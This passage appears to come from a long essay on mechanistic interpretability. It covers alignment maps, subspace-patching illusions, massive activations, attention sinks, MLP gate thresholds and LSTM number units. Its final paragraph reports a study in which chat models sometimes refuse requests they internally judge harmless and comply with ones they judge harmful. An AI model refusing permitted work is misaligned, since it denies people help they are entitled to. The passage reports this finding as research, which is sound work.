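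Another experiment used indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a text such as "Anna and Tom found a map. Tom gave it to" with "Anna". The proposed algorithm records which of the two people is the giver and then outputs the other name. Among the Pythia language models tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task and those with 31 and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly before the models had been trained. An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied it.

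These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But a map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another, apparently because it had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for the giver.

One reply is to allow only rotations, because the next layer can easily extract anything that lies along a direction by multiplying the state by a matrix. But some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, with a vector's direction identifying a symbol and its magnitude identifying the symbol's position. A search restricted to rotations could miss such a variable. Geiger and colleagues report no known example of one in a pretrained large language model.

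Sutter and colleagues also found that the accuracy of rotations followed the performance of the 410-million-parameter model during training, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. They therefore lean towards rotations, though they say they can't justify the preference formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may also learn part of it.

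*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) restricts its search to linear subspaces and uses two controls, a random subspace and a baseline for what a swap achieves without capturing the model's mechanism. The paper credits the learned subspace only with the margin above this baseline. The results from untrained Pythia models suggest another control, running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights.

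Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They grant that the network implements all these algorithms, because each map gives an experimenter real control over it, but they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. For instance, if the child has a general variable for sameness, she should still succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. They conclude that causal role alone is not enough for the kind of representation that explains such behaviour.

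They also say that reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but this is true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested on the pairs of objects. For that algorithm, which copied the first object, the map's accuracy stayed around 50 percent. The networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other two.

### Patches that activate a dormant direction

A swap along a single straight direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

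H₁ = x,  H₂ = 0,  H₃ = x

output = 0 · H₁ + 2 · H₂ + 1 · H₃

The input affects the output only through H₃. H₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because its weight in the output is 0. H₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value on every input.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 stores x. To test this, they replace the base state's component along v with the source's. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the calculation goes as follows:

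1. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5).
2. Their components along v differ by 4/√2, entirely because of H₁.
3. Moving the base state by this amount along v adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5, the number from the source.

The prediction succeeds, but the entire effect on the output comes from H₂, which is zero on every real input. The direction v correlates with x because of H₁, and the change in H₁ does not affect the output.

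Feed-forward blocks in transformers have many disconnected directions. Their hidden layers usually have more units than the residual stream has dimensions, so the matrix that writes to the stream must map some directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction probably exists in every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate a feature through the stream. In GPT-2, they found a direction that seemed to store the order of the names in the "Tom gave it to" task, in a layer that contributed almost nothing in an earlier analysis. They don't reject subspace patching in general, because they also found a direction in the residual stream for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

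Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They point out that the small network also has another description. Let w be the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. On natural inputs, v contributes x to the output, w contributes −x, and H₃ contributes x:

output = x − x + x

In this description, v does carry x, and w normally cancels v's effect. The patch changes v without changing w, so the two no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible that so many layers of a real model contain pairs of directions that cancel perfectly.

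Both descriptions are mathematically correct, but that doesn't make v an equally good candidate for a representation. Setting H₁ and H₂ to zero removes both v and w, and the network still copies every number correctly. The correlation between v and x therefore doesn't help explain the network's success, as it would have to for v to be a representation under Shea's theory.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect the illusion. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the remaining part has a much smaller effect. For H₃, the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a direction that the network uses. But this result depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than a unit vector, and according to the reply, Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one.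 Patching along the rescaled direction gives 5, so H₃ passes, and so does v. The rescaled test can't distinguish the two in a network with only one output number, and the example doesn't show how well the test works in a real layer.

The reply's point about GPT-2 is more damaging. Swaps in the feed-forward layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, although the model solves 91.6 percent of the examples without intervention. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much a swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores, and that gap can change considerably without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found no relevant structure. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), whose abstract attributes the illusion to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

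A researcher can't identify the misleading patch by checking only whether the whole state is natural, because swapping H₃ alone also gives a state that no input produces. That state is (1, 0, 5), and H₁ and H₃ are always equal in natural states. Only the patch along v gives a unit a value it never takes, by raising H₂ to 2. If the researcher keeps every unit within its natural range, as Liu and Chen did with later layers, the state (3, 2, 1) becomes (3, 0, 1) and the output returns to 1, while the swap of H₃ still gives 5. Grant and colleagues instead try to prevent the problem by adding a term to the training objective that keeps edited states closer to natural ones.

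### Many explanations for one network

Even a perfect alignment may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation of a given type.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then interpreted the units in these circuits as logic gates and found 25 different explanations that fitted the activations exactly.

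They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, and there were 159 perfect mappings in total. The algorithms give the same answers but use different intermediate variables. The first computes whether at least one input is true, while the second computes whether A is true and B is false. A researcher who tested only the first might say that some units represent "at least one", without knowing that the second algorithm, which has no such variable, aligns just as well.

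Exclusive or has only four combinations of true and false inputs, so there are few opportunities to expose a wrong explanation. A richer task might rule out more of the alternative explanations. But researchers can't list every candidate in a large model, and Méloux and colleagues note that they have no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. They discuss accepting several explanations as long as each helps researchers predict or control the model, adopting stricter criteria, and requiring different kinds of evidence to agree.

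### What a successful intervention supports

A successful swap supports a causal claim about the inputs tested, but *Position* argues that it does not necessarily support a prediction about new examples. In the arithmetic study, the researchers can therefore claim that the subspace influences the models' judgements. To justify the label "arithmetic truth", they would need to show that the state still indicates the truth on equations the model misjudges, since truth and judgement match on all the others.

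The blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a more general version of this problem. In its example, a model has two inputs that always have the same value, but only one affects the output. An explanation that uses the wrong input can still be a valid causal abstraction, and the error shows up only when the inputs differ. One commenter suggested that such an explanation should state the condition that the inputs are equal. Similarly, a researcher who has tested an arithmetic model only on equations it classifies correctly could claim that a state tracks the truth on those equations, without claiming that it represents truth.

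## Why do language models fail without certain values that hardly change?

Many large language models contain a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest and stay almost the same whatever the model reads. Some of these models fail if a researcher sets the large activations to zero, but work normally if each one is replaced with a fixed nonzero number. These large activations are the clearest known case of activations that a network needs but that don't seem to represent anything.

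### Four numbers among 40,000

Researchers had noticed very large values in GPT-2 by 2021. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found such values in many other models, named them massive activations and tested what happens without them. They gave Llama 2 7B short sentences and recorded the residual stream in a middle layer, about 40,000 numbers in all. The median size was 0.2, but the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. By their definition, an activation is massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

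The four numbers appear only in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the stream, and only at two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, massive activations appear only at the first token, whatever it is. In Mixtral 8x7B, they also appear at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In Llama 2 7B, they appear abruptly in the second of 32 layers, stay nearly the same until layer 30 and then shrink.

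The largest activations vary little from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6 percent of the average. For an activation of median size, the standard deviation (0.3) was larger than the average (0.2).

Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation continue. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. (A model that always had to guess among five equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 5.) They also measured the average accuracy on five tests of reading and reasoning:

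| Massive activations in Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Random guessing would score about 40 percent on these five tests, so zeroing at most four numbers left the model no better than chance. Zeroing equally many activations of median size did no harm, but this control is weak because changing 0.2 to zero is a far smaller edit than changing 2,622 to zero. The last row gives stronger evidence. The averages came from a different dataset, so the model received the same few numbers for every text, and it still performed as well as before. These numbers must therefore be present for the model to work, even though they don't have to vary with the text.

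Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like bias parameters, the fixed numbers that many networks add at each layer. They found similar constants in some image models, including in the extra "register" tokens that engineers add to some of these models.

### How a block writes the constant

Two years later, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (a different Sun) traced how the constant arises. In Llama 2 7B, it comes from a single feed-forward block, the fourth of the model's 64 blocks. As described earlier, such a block computes D · (SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux). For the tokens that will carry a massive activation, SiLU returns the entries of Gx almost unchanged, so the block computes roughly D · (Gx ⊙ Ux). The input x now appears twice in each product, and doubling it quadruples the result. In the few dimensions that become massive, one direction s accounts for nearly all of the output:

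F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ · (s · x)²

F(x)ₖ is what the block adds to dimension k, and λₖ is a number that depends only on the block's weights. λₖ is exceptionally large in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and both dimensions share nearly the same direction s. A token whose vector points along s therefore gets a very large value, or spike, in both dimensions. The ratio of the two spikes always equals the ratio of the two λs, however well the token lines up with s.

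The first token's vector lines up with s because the token can attend only to itself. Each early attention block therefore only multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, and the result points towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the first position, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent produced a spike. Most exceptions were rare characters that seldom appeared in the training data. Full stops and line breaks can also produce a spike later in the text because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does.

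The values that later blocks add to these dimensions are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike, so the spike stays in the residual stream. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign, which cancels it before the model predicts the next token.

### How normalisation removes what is left of the variation

Between those blocks, every attention block receives the stream through RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096, so √d is 64. The four numbers above fit the formula for the spike, since 2,622/1,547 is 1.69 and 802/477 is 1.68. If each pair belongs to one token and we ignore the other dimensions, normalisation gives:

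| Pair in the residual stream | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (2,622, −1,547) | 3,044 | (55.1, −32.5) |
| (802, −477) | 933 | (55.0, −32.7) |

One pair is more than three times as large as the other, but after normalisation the next block receives nearly the same two numbers from both. An ordinary entry of 0.2 beside the larger pair shrinks to 0.004. Normalisation therefore erases most of the difference between the two tokens and produces a vector that is nearly constant across tokens and texts.

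This also explains why zeroing the spike does so much damage. Without the spike, the token's other entries come out of normalisation much larger, as in the earlier example with the entry of 100. Later blocks then receive a vector full of details about one word instead of the same two numbers they had always received.

### How a head uses the constant to contribute little

The attention weights of a head have to add up to one, even if no earlier token is relevant to what the head does. Most language models put the surplus weight on a token whose content hardly matters, usually the first. Xiao and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called such a token an attention sink. They also found that a model's predictions became much worse when its memory no longer included the first few tokens.

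The near-constant vector makes a good sink because a head's key matrix turns it into nearly the same key in every text. Training can therefore adjust the head's queries to give that key a moderately high score by default. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the scores for massive-activation tokens were typically slightly positive, while most others were negative.

Suppose a head can attend to 100 tokens, and gives the sink a score of 1 and the other 99 a score of −5 each (invented figures). After softmax, the sink's share of the attention is

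e¹ / (e¹ + 99 · e⁻⁵) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.67) = 80 percent.

The head's output is then 80 percent the sink's value vector, which is nearly the same in every text, and 20 percent a mixture of everything else. If one of the 99 tokens is relevant and scores 4, its share becomes 94 percent and the sink's falls to 5 percent. The sink lets a head stay nearly inactive until a relevant token appears, without a separate component to switch it off.

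In this account, the sink's key never changes, but the query does, and the query determines how much attention the sink receives. The query and the resulting attention weights may therefore depend on whether the text contains a relevant token, while the massive activation only supplies a fixed alternative to attend to.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) gives a related reason for sinks. Every attention block mixes information between tokens, and after many blocks the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. Sinks help prevent this because attention that goes to a sink does no mixing.

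### Replacing the constant with parameters

If heads only need a fixed key and value, engineers should be able to supply them directly. Sun, Chen and colleagues tried this by giving every head an additional key k′ and value v′, which the model learns in training and which are the same for every text:

output = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) · [V; v′]

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and d here is the size of a key. The head can now give its surplus attention to k′ instead of to a token. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an extra sink token at the start of every text, and one with these explicit attention biases. All three performed equally well, but only the first two developed massive activations.

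This experiment tests the proposed function more directly than an ablation. If massive activations represented something about the text, an extra key and value that are the same for every text could not have replaced them. But the experiment doesn't show what happens in other models, and a later replication only partly reproduced the result. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, again found that these key and value biases shrank the massive activations in GPT-2, though the model did worse at choosing plausible endings for short passages. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the largest activation was 1,416 without the biases and 1,512 with them. That model's heads gave much of their attention to the extra key in layers 3 to 6, then returned to attending to the first token.

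### Models that survive the removal

Owen and colleagues also repeated the ablation in a wide range of models, with very different results. These are some of the perplexities on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
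| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Massive activations are necessary in some models but not in others, even within one family. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models need them. Removing them tended to do more damage in models where the activations rise within a few layers, stay level and then fall quickly, but there were exceptions.

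The last column is less informative than it looks. Owen and colleagues started each text with a special beginning-of-sequence marker, as most of these models expect. The first position can't receive information from later ones, so its activations depend only on the token there. With the same marker always in that position, the activations are identical for every text, and replacing them with their average changes nothing. The replacement could have done harm only at other positions, such as full stops. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their main tests without the marker, so their first token differed from text to text and the average could have been a poor substitute for the real value.

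A fixed value isn't necessarily the best one for the model either. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the first token's state in Qwen3-4B barely changed between tasks. They argue that this rigidity makes attention less responsive to the text. When they masked some of the dimensions that normalisation amplifies most, the model's score on a test of school science questions rose from 86.7 to 87.5 percent without further training. The gain is small, but it came from weakening a state that many models fail without.

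### Necessity to a network and necessity to a task

These ablations show only what one trained network needs. An activation is necessary to the task if every network that performs the task must have something like it. The other weights of Llama 2 7B developed alongside the massive activations and now depend on them, but a model trained differently might not need them.

To find out, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. For each model they measured the perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is roughly the share of attention heads that use a sink:

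| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

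The second and third rows have about as many sinks as the standard model, or more, but much smaller spikes. The fourth has spikes ten times as large and few sinks. The last has little of either. All of these models predict text at least as well as the standard one, so neither massive activations nor attention sinks are necessary to predict text this well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because of how standard transformers normalise their activations, and that models can form sinks in other ways.

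They compared the models mainly by perplexity, after relatively short training, so they could have missed a difference in some particular ability. Other researchers have also found that the link between spikes and sinks varies between models. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), they held the three most extreme dimensions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models at zero or at their medians, and the effect on sinks depended on the architecture.

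The gate in the last row multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's state. This lets the model directly reduce a head's output when it isn't needed. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced this design and reported that sinks disappeared in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. In one comparison, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. The Qwen3-Next model uses such a gate, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026). That paper also found that the gate acts selectively, preserving 74 percent of the variation most closely aligned with the sink and 94.5 percent of the variation least aligned with it.

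When Sun, Canziani and colleagues used gates with fixed settings, or gates that depended only on a token's position, the sink ratio stayed above 40 percent. A gate could replace the sink only if it responded to the current state of the text. This agrees with the example above, in which the sink's share of the head's attention depends on whether anything in the text is relevant to the head.

An attention sink can also be necessary to every network with a given architecture, even if the task doesn't require it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) examines a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that a one-layer model with softmax attention can get its error close to zero only by giving nearly all its attention to a fixed sink wherever there is no trigger.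 In a model with several layers, at least one layer must form a sink at some non-trigger position. But when the researchers replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to add up to one, the model solved the task without a sink, so the task itself doesn't require one.

However, softmax alone doesn't produce a sink. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, removed almost all the sink without changing the architecture, by training for a different objective. Their models had only about a million parameters, and gating did not have its published effect at that size, so the result may not carry over to large models.

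None of this proves by itself that massive activations represent nothing. Two networks can do the same task with different representations, so an activation may represent something even if the task can be done without it. The main evidence that massive activations represent nothing is that fixed values work as well as the natural ones. The retrained models help explain what the fixed values are for.

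### Where the size comes from

The size of a massive activation seems to depend more on how engineers train a model than on anything in its training texts. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked these activations during the training of their own 51-million-parameter model and the Pythia models. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was an important influence. The massive activation did not peak during the experiment without weight decay, but when they used it, the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling λ would halve the peak.

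The activation's size carries information about the weight decay λ only in the sense that a map carries information about the ink it was printed with. Normalisation removes most of that size before later blocks use the state, and the model's behaviour doesn't depend on information about λ.

The size of these values may matter more while the model is training than when it runs. During training, a token that many later tokens attend to receives correction signals from all of them. Normalisation divides the combined signal by the token's overall magnitude, so a large spike weakens the signal. McClendon and colleagues tested this proposal, which they credit to Chen, Lin and Yao, by removing large dimensions one at a time. The product of the signal's strength and the token's overall magnitude stayed nearly the same, between 0.89 and 0.95, regardless of which dimension supplied the magnitude.

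Which dimensions become massive seems to depend on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in their random seed, and no dimension was among the three largest in more than one version. In the version whose training they followed closely, the final three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. These dimensions could still represent something, since two networks could store the same content in different dimensions. But we can't use a label for dimension 1415 of one model to infer anything about dimension 1415 of another.

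The dimensions can also substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. A researcher who ablated them only individually would have underestimated their combined effect, as with the two rocks in Mueller's example.

### Does a massive activation mean "start of sequence"?

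One could object that massive activations do represent something, namely the beginning of the text. In Llama 2 13B, dimension 2100 is very large at the first token and ordinary everywhere else, so anyone who looked at it across all positions could find the first token of any text. Although the value at the first position hardly changes from text to text, the pattern across positions carries information about position, so it meets Harding's first criterion.

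It even appears to make mistakes. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a text repeats one word many times, models treat the repeated tokens as though they were first tokens, turn them into sinks and go on to produce the wrong output. The reason is that attention averages the value vectors of the tokens it covers. If a token sees only copies of itself, all those vectors are the same vector v, and since the weights w add up to one,

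w₁v + w₂v + … + wₙv = v.

A first token gets the same result from attending to itself, so the next layer can't distinguish the two. Someone defending the label could say the state misrepresents the repeated word as the start of the text.

Other experiments make it doubtful that the state tracks the start of a text as such. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment on GPT2-XL, which adds a learned vector for each position. When the vectors for the first position and a later one were swapped, the sink moved to the later token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that in three models that use a beginning-of-sequence marker, the marker developed a sink and massive activations at position 16 when it was moved there. The paper also reports tests of five models on texts consisting of a single repeated token. The first token was no longer a sink in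 any of them, but adding one different token restored the sink in most of the models.

In all these cases, early attention seems to leave a token almost unmixed with others, or the token carries a vector the model has learned to treat in the same way. The token is usually the first one, but in Llama 2 7B the first full stop also has massive activations. The model predicts texts of more than one sentence well, although it would be wrong about the start of almost every such text if these activations meant "start of text". A follower of Millikan would ask what has to be true for later heads to succeed when they use the state. The heads need a token with a familiar key and a harmless value, and it doesn't have to be the first.

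The first position is a convenient place for a constant because every text has one and every later token can attend to it. If a hotel keeps a fire extinguisher beside each exit, the extinguishers reliably indicate where the exits are, but a guest who puts out a fire with one isn't using that information. Similarly, a head that puts its surplus attention on the first token uses the constant stored there, whether or not it also uses the fact that the token is first.

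The GPT-2 model with explicit attention biases supports this reading. Its additional key and value belong to no position, so they can't mark the start of anything, and the model trained just as well without massive activations. But a head in another model might still use the same state to compute a token's distance from the beginning. To test this, a researcher could copy the massive activations to a token in the middle of a text. If they serve only as a sink, the copy should attract attention and change little else. If they also mark the beginning, the model should make specific mistakes about position, such as naming the token after the copy when asked for the second word of the text.

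## Does a gate represent the condition under which it opens?

A gate lets another signal pass only in some circumstances, so its state carries information about those circumstances, but it may not represent them. A supermarket's automatic door opens only when someone approaches, yet few people would say that the open door represents a customer. The signal from the door's sensor is a better candidate. The door also has a sensitivity setting, which determines how strong the sensor's signal must be to open it. Changing this setting could keep the door open all day, even though the setting carries no information about customers. Neural networks contain counterparts of the door, the sensor and the setting, and damage to any of them can make a network fail.

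### A constant that keeps gates shut

In Phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters, each hidden unit of a feed-forward block computes

GELU(w · x + b)

Here x is the normalised vector from the residual stream, w is the unit's weights and b is its bias parameter. GELU is a smooth function much like SiLU, so the unit is nearly shut when w · x + b is well below zero. Each unit gates its own signal, whereas in a Llama-type block one number gates another. Most units are shut most of the time, with the median unit positive at 7.6 percent of tokens, compared with 48 percent in an untrained copy of the model.

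Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, investigated what keeps them shut. We can split x into its average over many texts, x̄, and the remainder, δ:

w · x + b = (w · x̄ + b) + w · δ

The part in brackets is the same for every token. At layer 10, the median of w · x̄ was −1.23 and the median of b was −0.02. In a unit with these values, the remainder must contribute more than 1.25 to bring the sum above zero. If a token's remainder contributes 1.0, the sum is −0.25 and the unit stays nearly shut. Without the average, the sum would be 0.98 and the unit would open. The average thus sets the threshold, as the bias parameter might be expected to, and outweighs the bias in more than 99.9 percent of the units at this layer. Tuomi calls the average a carried reference because nearly every layer adds a little to it and the residual stream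 carries it along.

To test whether the units depend on the reference, Tuomi changed its strength at layer 10 and counted how many activations exceeded 0.5. The last column shows how far the model's predictions for the next token moved from the original ones, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical:

| Reference at layer 10 | Change in the share of activations above 0.5 | Divergence of the predictions |
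|---|---|---|
| Removed | +8.6 percentage points | 0.519 |
| Halved | +2.3 | 0.040 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | −0.9 | 0.060 |
| Unchanged, with an equal amount removed along a random direction | +0.15 | 0.022 |

The share was originally about 1 percent, so removing the reference multiplied it about ninefold. Later layers gradually rebuild the reference, which limits the damage. When Tuomi removed the reference at every measured layer from the sixth onwards, the divergence rose to 4.38.

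Removing a large component also makes normalisation enlarge everything else, which could open the gates by itself. Tuomi therefore changed the component's direction but kept its size at every token. With a random direction, the share of activations above 0.5 rose by 7.8 points, almost as much as with removal. With the average direction from layer 18, it rose by only 0.3 points and the divergence was 0.004. So these units depend on a particular direction in the stream, and matching the component's size isn't enough. It makes sense that layer 18's direction worked, since its cosine similarity with layer 10's is 0.94. The other replacements all had similarities of 0.1 or less, so the experiment doesn't show how close a substitute has to be.

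The gates also open without any edit when the text is one token repeated many times. Normalisation then divides the stream by an unusually large number, and at layer 24 the reference shrinks from 7.1 to 1.0. The share of positive activations rises from about 9 to 79 percent. This answers the objection that the edits produced states the model never enters. However, the input is extremely unusual, and the effect did not occur with a text made of four different tokens.

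These results come from a single-author preprint. The tests that changed the reference's strength also worked in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Tuomi tried the replacement directions only in Phi-2, at one layer. Two models from Meta's OPT family don't rely on such a reference, because another learned parameter almost exactly cancels its effect on the gates. So the reference, like the massive activations, is necessary to some trained networks, but predicting text apparently doesn't require it.

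### Could the reference represent the kind of text?

The reference works like the door's sensitivity setting, but it varies somewhat with the input. Tuomi compared the average direction for one set of prose texts with the averages for other inputs. The cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.98 for other prose, 0.76 to 0.84 for computer code and at most 0.05 for a repeated token. In the untrained copy, prose and code had almost the same average, so training produced the difference between them. The direction therefore carries information about whether the model is reading prose or code, and one could propose that it represents this.

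A difference between two averages is weak evidence for that proposal. Brackets and indentation are common in code, so a model that represents them will have a different average for code than for prose, even if no later unit uses the average to tell the two apart. The strength of the reference at a particular token also reveals little about the text, since a linear model combining twelve simple features of the text predicted only 11 percent of the variation in strength.

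Tuomi also trained a small model with its attention blocks disabled, so it predicted the next token from the current one alone. Its units developed nearly the same thresholds, and the average input again supplied about 99 percent of them. This model had no information about the kind of text beyond what a single token reveals, so the reference can function without that information. Tuomi compared only one training run of each kind, and a larger model might still use the reference for a second purpose.

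A researcher could settle this by giving Phi-2 a piece of code and replacing the average for code with the average for prose, at the same strength. If the direction represents the kind of text, the model's predictions should shift toward those it makes for prose, for instance by predicting an ordinary word where a bracket is due. If the direction only sets thresholds, the wrong units may open and the predictions may get worse, but they shouldn't shift toward prose in particular. A second replacement direction, equally far from the average for code, would show how much damage to expect from the distance alone.

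### A gate that follows the sentence

Other gates change with the input from one word to the next. The clearest examples are in the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory value C in each unit. At every word, the unit updates its memory and produces an output:

C(new) = f · C(old) + i · c

output = o · tanh(C(new))

The number c is a candidate for the new memory, and tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1. At each word, the network computes the three gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1. The forget gate f determines how much of the old memory the unit keeps (despite its name, a value of 1 means the unit forgets nothing). The input gate i determines how much of c the unit stores, and the output gate o determines how much of the memory the unit passes on.

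In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM language model chooses between "greet" and "greets" after "The boys near the car". The model has to retain the plural number of "boys" while it processes the singular noun "car". They set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn. Zeroing unit 776 reduced accuracy on sentences like this one from 92 to 48 percent, but did little harm when the subject was singular. Zeroing unit 988 did little harm when the subject was plural, but reduced accuracy from 87 to 54 percent when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun.

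The gates protect the memory of these two units. Suppose unit 776 holds −1 after "boys", and the candidate value at "car" is +1 (invented figures). With f = 1 and i = 0, the new memory is 1 · (−1) + 0 · 1 = −1, so the unit still indicates a plural. With f = 0 and i = 1, the new memory would be +1 and the plural would be lost. Lakretz and colleagues found roughly the first pattern between the subject and the verb, though the input gate closed one word late.

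The number units, 776 and 988, are good candidates for a representation of the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues observed, without reporting a count, that these units almost always indicated the right number even when the network went on to choose the wrong verb. They suspect that other units, which follow the most recent noun, caused those mistakes. If so, the number units record a property of the sentence, not just the answer the network is about to give.

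Some input must control how long the gates protect the memory. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicts how many phrases of the sentence are still incomplete. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the main verb, even when other nouns and verbs come in between, and then its activity drops abruptly. Its connections to the number units' gates are exceptionally strong compared with the other connections into those gates. They push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0 while the unit is active, and in the opposite directions once its activity turns negative.

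Unit 1150 corresponds to the door's sensor. It carries information about whether the main verb is still to come, and the number units' gates use this information. The match between the unit's activity and the structure of the sentence helps to explain why the network gets the verb right. So the unit plausibly meets the three criteria that most philosophers accept. The forget gates carry much of the same information, but they may only relay it. If so, they would not count as representations for Ramsey, though they might for Millikan.

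Zeroing the whole group of units that track syntax significantly lowered accuracy on most tests with an intervening noun, but 776 and 988 were the only single units whose loss consistently brought accuracy on these harder sentences down to about chance. A researcher who relied on single ablations would have found where the network stores the subject's number, but could easily have missed unit 1150, which seems to determine how long the network keeps it. The evidence for this role is still mostly the unit's activity and connections, because Lakretz and colleagues did not set it to chosen values and check for the expected mistakes.

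### When the usual trigger is not the content

A gate can also be mislabelled as representing the condition that usually opens it. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the internal signal that triggers a refusal is usually strongest when a request is harmful. A researcher could easily mistake that signal for a representation of harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that three chat models encode harmfulness separately from the refusal signal. The two usually agree, but the models sometimes refuse requests that they internally classify as harmless and comply with requests that they classify as harmful.

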